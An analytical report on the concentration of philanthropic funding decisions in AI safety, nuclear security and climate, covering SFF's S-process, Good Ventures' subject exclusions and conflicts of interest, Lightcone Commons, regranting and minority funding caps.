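In March 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) told applicants that it generally did not track what grantees did after a grant. Later that year, the company that runs its grant rounds set limits on whom it would support. According to Manifund, the company does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI.

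SFF announced its main 2026 recommendations on 30 September, including one for the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. Three days later it publicly withdrew that recommendation, saying it had since learned of public statements by Wentworth that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". He had received an earlier, faster grant, but the funders would not pay the rest. It is unclear how much of his income this was. Manifund quotes SFF's explanation but neither the statements nor a reply from Wentworth, so its account isn't enough to judge whether the decision was fair.

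It does establish the reason for the decision, because SFF itself gave the reason. A funder withdrew money from a researcher over what he had said in public, with no suggestion that his research was poor. In the SBTi case, by contrast, the funder denied any involvement, and outsiders could only point to its motive and the timing.

The two limits are likely to affect grantees differently. Most people can tell whether they are advocating violence, but whether an essay will "inflame and coarsen" a debate depends on how other people react to it. A researcher who wants to call an AI company reckless therefore has to guess what SFF will think, and a cautious one may leave out things SFF would not have minded.

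The Survival and Flourishing Fund said one track of the same grant round was about how to avoid concentrations of authority that oppress freedom of speech. The contrast is awkward but not a contradiction, because a private fund that declines to pay for someone's work doesn't stop them from speaking.

So a funder that supplies a small share of the field's money can also punish speech. Its size mainly affects how much the grantee loses. Wentworth could still apply to the funders that supply the other 94%, while a researcher whom Coefficient rejected for the same reason would lose access to most of the field's money.

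Even then, the funders are not fully separate. Moskovitz financed almost half of SFF's 2026 main round, and SFF said "the Funders", meaning Moskovitz and Tallinn, had refused to pay. If Moskovitz shared the objection, it could also count against Wentworth at Coefficient.

### Refusing to fund a subject

Good Ventures decided in 2024 to stop funding several small areas that together made up less than 5% of its yearly grants. It also stopped entering new causes by default. Staff at Open Philanthropy had wanted to explore AI welfare, which they called digital minds, but Good Ventures did not want to fund it. Work on wild animals and farmed shrimp also lost support. Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy, apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise and acknowledged that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk.

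The decision is a rare case where the donor and the grantmaker visibly disagreed. Open Philanthropy's staff could still recommend a grant, but they needed another donor to fund it.

Moskovitz explained his reasons publicly. He worried that research on digital minds would make people think AI safety was about conscious machines turning on humanity. He had thought about insect welfare for a long time and still wasn't convinced that it deserved funding ahead of chickens, cows or pigs. When critics summed this up as fear of bad publicity, he objected that grants also used up his energy, attention and political influence. He also didn't want to discover that he had funded a platform for someone he loathed.

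He had once considered endowing an independent regranter to make such decisions for him, but his team convinced him that critics would still hold him responsible. He cited San Francisco, where people blamed him for supporting a controversial district attorney, although Good Ventures had only funded unrelated work by a group that later backed the attorney.

These are understandable concerns for a donor, but several have little to do with whether the work is good. When Good Ventures acts on them, a whole subject may have to find a new main funder, whereas hardly anyone would notice if a donor with 1% of a field's money did the same.

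The 5% figure also leaves out projects that people never proposed because they expected a refusal. Oliver Habryka, a critic who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a former grantee, said Moskovitz's decisions were having a chilling effect. Moskovitz accepted this account, but said the effect was not his aim and that he would try to reduce it. Habryka also said that Open Philanthropy staff had discouraged him several times from building new channels for other donors' money. That would be a serious charge against a dominant funder, but it rests mostly on his recollection of informal conversations. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear it and that he wanted more funders too.

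In 2026 Moskovitz became one of the first donors to Lightcone Commons, the funding platform that Habryka had launched, even though Habryka had said publicly that he thought the two organisations' giving was harmful overall. This is some evidence against retaliation. However, few grantees are as well known as Habryka, so others may not feel safe criticising funders publicly.

In October 2025 Good Ventures became willing to support work on digital minds again and to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work case by case. But that same month Coefficient Giving told other donors that some conservative groups with useful things to contribute on AI policy might still not suit Good Ventures. Part of the reason is that a right-of-centre organisation has more influence if its funders are recognisably right-of-centre, so it might do better without Moskovitz's money even if he offered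 it.

Coefficient also told donors that it could typically find them grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. Coefficient was trying to attract donors, and part of the advantage comes from the value of having varied funders. Still, the field's largest grantmaker was in effect admitting that its main donor passes over some of the best opportunities.

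Other funders have filled some of the gaps. Macroscopic supports work on AI welfare, and Longview has had a private fund for digital minds. Coefficient was slow to expand its own technical safety grants and says it was glad that AISTOF had been funding such work independently. These examples support Lewars's argument that a second funder may notice what the largest one misses, although Macroscopic and Longview's fund both have much less money than Good Ventures.

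### A funder's financial interest

Tuna and Moskovitz own no part of OpenAI, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*, but in 2021 Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The stake was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025. Earlier that year the couple had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle so that any large return would go to philanthropy. Tuna said this would also "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

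The stake matters because Coefficient spends heavily on AI policy. A law that Coefficient's grantees support could raise Anthropic's costs, or hurt its competitors more than it hurts Anthropic. No known grant decision has been traced to the stake, but an outsider could reasonably wonder whether it has influenced any.

Moving the shares ended the couple's chance of personal profit, but their philanthropy still had a financial interest in the company, because a higher share price would leave it more money to give away. Transformer put Anthropic's value at $380 billion in February 2026, and it reached $1.5 trillion when the company went public later that year, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. If the nonprofit kept its shares, they could now be worth around $2 billion, roughly a tenth of the $21 billion that Forbes India counted in Moskovitz's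 fortune and Good Ventures combined.

Coefficient announced a stricter rule for its own investments on 22 October 2026, according to Manifund. By default, it and Good Ventures would keep no stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, so that Coefficient's policy funding stays independent of any financial interest in those companies. The foundation says Coefficient expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in this way by the end of 2027, but the future value of the shares is uncertain.

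This is a real sacrifice, and it goes further than moving shares into another of the donor's own charitable vehicles. But "by default" allows exceptions, and a rule about companies that Coefficient and Good Ventures invest in may not cover the Anthropic shares that Moskovitz bought himself. The donated shares could also replace cash. If Coefficient had already planned to give the malaria charity $100 million and the shares replace that grant, the investment still frees $100 million for its other causes.

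The rule can't address personal ties either. Karnofsky, who once ran Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei. His former colleagues at Open Philanthropy might trust Anthropic more than they otherwise would, even if none of them owned shares in it.

A financial interest does not always predict what a funder will support. Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026). Yet he wants legal limits on AI that could easily reduce the value of such companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Tallinn and Moskovitz have a lot of money tied to AI, but gives no figures.

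Astralis avoids the problem by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. This policy could cost it large donations, since Anthropic's seven co-founders alone have promised to give away shares worth $112 billion at the listing price.

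## Attempts to spread funding decisions

Funders in all three fields have tried to involve more people in funding decisions. Some looked for new donors, some let other people choose the grants, and some paid for advice to newcomers. None set up a comparison group, so most of the evidence is what they have published about their own efforts.

### A shared fund and a consortium in nuclear security

In 2013 the MacArthur Foundation gave the Ploughshares Fund $400,000 over two years to start the Innovation Fund Collaborative on Nuclear Security. Carnegie, Hewlett and the Skoll Global Threats Fund were the other proposed partners. *Ploughshares Fund*, MacArthur's list of its grants to the organisation, describes a "risk-tolerant, venture capital approach" that would support unusual participants and new ideas.

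The collaborative became N Square. For two years it worked mainly as a regranter, making small grants to projects that established foundations might have found too speculative. N Square's *After Eight* (2023) says this work "proved unsatisfying" because it didn't change how the field operated. N Square turned instead to building a network of nuclear specialists and outsiders such as game designers and film-makers, and had 122 fellows by March 2023.

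The trial of shared grantmaking was small as well as short. MacArthur contributed $200,000 a year while spending about $10 million a year on nuclear work, so about 98% of that money still went through its usual process. The trial's backers were all established funders in the field. Ploughshares, the host, was one of Hewlett's "anchor" grantees. It received $3.3 million of the $24.7 million that Hewlett's nuclear programme gave over seven years, according to *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative*.

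One of the funders told N Square that the experiment led to work with organisations "that we wouldn’t have otherwise funded". The collaborative was meant to produce this result, but the funder didn't name the organisations. Because the funders didn't know what innovation in the field would look like, they had agreed not to set specific targets, which left them with nothing to measure the results against. N Square's *Sustaining Connections and Cooperation* acknowledges that the staff fell somewhat short of changing the field's structure and often moved on too quickly to follow up on their programmes.

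Between 2018 and 2022, MacArthur also awarded Ploughshares about $289,000 for a "nuclear field coordinator", who helped a few funders plan their grants together. Joint planning can prevent duplication, but it can also make several funders act more like a single funder.

The consortium that Carnegie launched in April 2025 is larger, with $10.2 million to give out over two years. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* lists the other backers as Longview Philanthropy, PAX sapiens and Founders Pledge, and reports that the members will decide together who gets the money. Longview and Founders Pledge advise individual donors, so some of the consortium's money comes from outside the older foundations.

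The consortium may do less to spread decisions. A think tank can apply once instead of four times, but it then gets only one decision. The members can still make their own grants, and Carnegie Corporation of New York awarded its $3.2 million separately, four months after the consortium's first call for proposals. The consortium's grants will probably be at least $500,000 each, which would allow at most 20 and could rule out the smallest groups. The four members would have to publish how each of them ranked the proposals, not just a list of winners, to show whether they chose anything that Carnegie would have rejected.

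### Advice for new climate donors

Hewlett has tried to bring more donors into climate philanthropy. It helped found the Climate Leadership Initiative, which advises wealthy families new to the subject, and supports it with flexible funding. Kitt, who leads the initiative's team, explains in the Hewlett Foundation's *How Climate Leadership Initiative is accelerating climate philanthropy* that the initiative helps families set criteria and initial goals, then finds them a portfolio of grantees. She adds that established funders can help by sharing their expertise and strategies and by working with the newcomers on large plans.

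This could bring in a lot of money without much variety. A family that takes its goals, criteria and list of grantees from advisers close to Hewlett could easily fund the same groups as Hewlett. Kitt describes a change in scale, saying that climate groups used to "dream in $5 million or $10 million increments" and that the new money has encouraged them to plan for more.

No published evidence shows whether the families funded different things. A fair test would compare their grantees with Hewlett's, and with those of new climate donors who took no advice. Kresge and MacArthur paid for much of the climate justice and low-income housing work in Nisbet's sample, but this is weak evidence for advised giving because both were established foundations with their own programmes.

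### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses evaluators

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has the most elaborate method for spreading decisions, which it calls the S-process, for "simulation". According to *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*, the funders first agree on a set of evaluators, who read the applications and discuss them over several meetings.

For each applicant, the evaluators enter a curve showing how valuable each additional dollar would be, rather than voting yes or no. The first $100,000 might keep a research group open, while the fifth $100,000 might only pay for a nicer office. The funders enter similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much they would value letting each one direct more money. The software then cycles through the evaluators, giving each one's next dollar to the applicant for whom that evaluator values it most.

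Suppose a funder lets two evaluators, Ann and Ben, direct $200,000 each in grants of $100,000. Ann's first choice is a laboratory and her second is a journal. Ben's first choice is a campaign that Ann considers worthless, and his second is the same laboratory. They take turns, starting with Ann. She funds the laboratory, Ben funds the campaign, and Ann funds the journal. Because the laboratory already has its $100,000, Ben moves on to his third choice. If every grant had needed both votes, only the laboratory would have received anything.

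The method therefore protects minority opinions, including mistaken ones. As in the model with three independent funders, one enthusiast can get a harmful project funded. The main safeguard is that the funders always have the final say.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also creates a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", an artificial evaluator that averages all the evaluators' curves. It helps applicants that many evaluators like moderately. In 2025 it accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR.AI, according to SFF.

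The evaluators' choices in that round differed widely. Freedom Track evaluators recommended $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, while Main Track evaluators recommended $46,000. For SecureDNA, a biosecurity project, Main Track evaluators recommended $1.42 million and Freedom Track evaluators $77,000. Some of these gaps may overstate the disagreement, since an evaluator who likes a group may leave the funding to someone who has already supported it, as Ben did with the laboratory.

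### The Freedom Track in 2026

SFF expected to distribute most of its 2026 main round through the Main Track, but the Freedom Track received more than the other two tracks combined.

| Who chose the grants | 2025 estimate ($ million) | 2025 result | 2026 estimate ($ million) | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track evaluators | 6–12 | 15.0 | 10–20 | 13.5 |
| Freedom Track evaluators | 2–4 | 14.0 | 2–4 | 31.2 |
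| Fairness Track evaluators | 2–4 | 1.8 | 2–4 | 8.0 |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | none | 3.6 | none | 10.4 |

These totals show who chose the grants but are a poor guide to what the grants were for. Evaluators on every track consider all eligible applications, and in 2025 they often chose ones from outside their own track. Only $1.1 million of that year's money went to applications aimed at freedom alone, and another $10.7 million to those aimed at both freedom and fairness. Much of the $31.2 million in 2026 may therefore have paid for ordinary AI safety work.

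The Survival and Flourishing Fund's two funders, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, decide at the end how much weight each evaluator gets, so the result depended heavily on them. The fund planned for three evaluators on the Freedom Track and six on the Main Track. With those numbers, the average Freedom evaluator directed $10.4 million and the average Main evaluator $2.2 million. The funders evidently found some evaluators' recommendations much more convincing than others'.

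This could still be real diversity if the favoured evaluators chose projects that the two men would never have found or liked. Oliver Habryka, who helped develop the method, says Tallinn recruits people with quite different perspectives and gives them a lot of freedom. But the funders also choose whom to invite back. Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz were Freedom evaluators in 2025 and, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), in 2024 as well. In 2026 the process seriously considered the opinions of twelve people, but two donors decided how much each opinion counted. SFF could find out how much the evaluators changed the grants by asking the funders to write down their own preferred grants before the round begins.

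### Delays and backlash

The 2026 round took more than five months from the application deadline to the announcement. Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that organises SFF's rounds, said the process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". Manifund also quotes him as saying that the company did not facilitate some grants that evaluators had recommended. The organisers therefore made some of the funding decisions too, although descriptions of the method usually mention only funders and evaluators.

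The company has since formed a panel of nine outside organisations to give opinions on disputed grants, and it had to correct earlier messages implying that the panel could veto those grants. Three of the four named members (the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation) received SFF recommendations in 2025. The panel's advice isn't binding, but it is awkward to ask grantees about grants to organisations that may compete with them for money.

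A Main Track evaluator from the 2026 round described other problems in *SFF is very suboptimal*. The software was full of bugs, the work took much longer than the promised 30 hours, and many evaluators had no experience of grantmaking or misunderstood the curves they were drawing. The evaluator still estimates that SFF's grants achieve over half of what a better system could with the same budget. A staff member replied that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 of about 200 proposals, and that more than $8 million had already gone out in April and May through a faster type of grant.

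Another evaluator endorsed the criticism and said that SFF had suggested waiting until September to write about the issue that most worried the evaluator. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), an evaluator who had served in four SFF rounds was more positive overall but agreed that the process "was clearly breaking down" under the number of applications. Consulting more people takes time, so it may not fix the delays that Lewars associates with large funders.

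### Lightcone Commons

Habryka's alternative opened in July 2026. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes it as a platform on which any number of funders can share applications and evaluators. Funders can follow one evaluator, divide their money among several, bring their own evaluator or choose grants themselves.

The platform also divides the cost when funders want the same grant. Suppose one funder with a $3 million budget would give a project up to $100,000, and another with a $1 million budget would give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, paying $75,000 and $25,000, and the second funder pays the other $50,000 alone. No funder or evaluator can block another's grant. This protects unpopular ideas but leaves funders no collective way to stop dangerous ones.

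Evaluators earn a standard rate of 2% of the money they direct, so someone who directs $5 million earns $100,000. The fee pays for careful work, but it also rewards evaluators for recommending what funders already favor.

The platform has new donors, but many of the people involved were already funding or evaluating grants elsewhere. Tallinn and Moskovitz are among its funders, and Tallinn made his $10 million conditional on $10 million from others. Habryka personally selects all the evaluators except those brought by funders. Of the fifteen evaluators Manifund lists, at least three (Scott Alexander, Nate Soares and Mowshowitz) had evaluated grants for SFF in 2024 or 2025. As of 1 November 2026, the platform expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round but had not published a list of grantees, so outsiders could not compare its choices with SFF's.

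### Regranting

In AI safety, Manifund gives individual regranters money to award without asking a committee. SFF has about 40 "Speculators" with budgets of roughly $400,000–500,000 each, who can approve grants between rounds. Their combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million. This is probably the widest spread of funding decisions in AI safety, but the Speculators are also gatekeepers, since more than 95% of the applications SFF evaluated in past rounds had first received a Speculator grant.

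BlueDot Impact, the training organisation, had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, averaging about $7,200 each. Lewars thinks very large funders handle small grants like these badly. BlueDot now makes the grants in a career programme it took over from Coefficient, but Coefficient still pays for at least part of the work.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, supports regranting when there is a particular reason for it, but writes in his annual letter that moving grantmaking staff to a grantee's payroll isn't "necessarily a big efficiency win". He is probably right about efficiency. The better argument for regranting is that the grantee's staff might disagree with the funder's, which a comparison of staff costs can't measure.

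### Coefficient's matching and minority limits

Coefficient Giving has tried to reduce the field's dependence on Good Ventures. It has opened its funds to other donors, and in 2025 it expanded its partnerships team from two people to ten. In AI safety, Coefficient usually advises donors on their own giving instead of pooling their money, so that policy groups can have funders who suit their politics or region. It has also occasionally offered to match other donors' gifts dollar for dollar.

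Many grantees want to keep Good Ventures below half of their income, which has a similar effect. If a group receives $1 million from other donors, it can accept just under $1 million from Good Ventures. If the other donors give $1.2 million, it can accept just under $1.2 million, so their extra $200,000 raises the group's possible income by about $400,000.

If a funder may supply at most a share *s* of a group's income, it can give up to *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) dollars for each dollar the group raises elsewhere. That is one dollar at a 50% cap and 25 cents at 20%, the cap that GiveWell applies to Coefficient and Good Ventures' support for its operations.

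The same rule makes losses worse. If an outside donor withdraws $200,000, a group already at the 50% limit must also give up $200,000 from Good Ventures or exceed the limit. The match brings in more money only if Good Ventures wants to give more. If it planned to give the group $600,000 anyway, a rise in outside funding from $1 million to $1.2 million doesn't increase its grant. If Good Ventures has a fixed budget, any extra money it gives the group comes from another grantee, so the field gains only the outside donor's contribution.

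Under this rule, an independent donor can influence where some of Good Ventures' money goes. But if the outside $1 million came from a donor who was following Coefficient's advice, all of the group's income would still depend on Coefficient's opinion, even though the group would meet its limit and its accounts would show two funders of about equal size.

### New money and old judgement

Many donors can rely on the judgement of a few evaluators. Longview Philanthropy reports that its Emerging Challenges Fund collected $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, but one team of grantmakers chose the grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists additional recommendations for outside donors. Donors who follow them give more money to projects that the same evaluators have already picked.

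The staff of different funders also overlap. The head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme moved to the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. That programme's advisory board includes the founder of AISTOF and Ajeya Cotra, who left Coefficient in 2025. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, several of its managers planned to keep making grants through Lightcone Commons and another fund. This overlap is unsurprising in a young field with few experienced grantmakers, and colleagues often disagree. But an applicant rejected by one funder may meet some of the same people at the next.

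New donors who take Coefficient's advice add variety when Good Ventures declines a project that Coefficient's staff like, because they can fund it instead. If the staff themselves underrate a subject, the donors they advise will probably miss it too, and the field needs a funder that makes its own decisions, as AISTOF did with technical safety research.

New donors also have to choose between two kinds of diversification. Giving to a group that gets most of its money from Good Ventures makes that group more independent but may not change what the field works on. Donors can instead fund a project that Good Ventures has passed over, which adds variety to the field's work but leaves Good Ventures' existing grantees as dependent as before. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, Good Ventures is often happy for flexible donors to skip the groups it fully funds and support good projects it doesn't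 fund.

Coefficient could help outsiders test whether new donors judge independently by confidentially showing a researcher which proposals it had turned down. The researcher could then count how many of them a new donor had funded. A donor that backed several projects Coefficient's staff had considered poor would be bringing a different judgement to the field, although some of those projects might well be poor.
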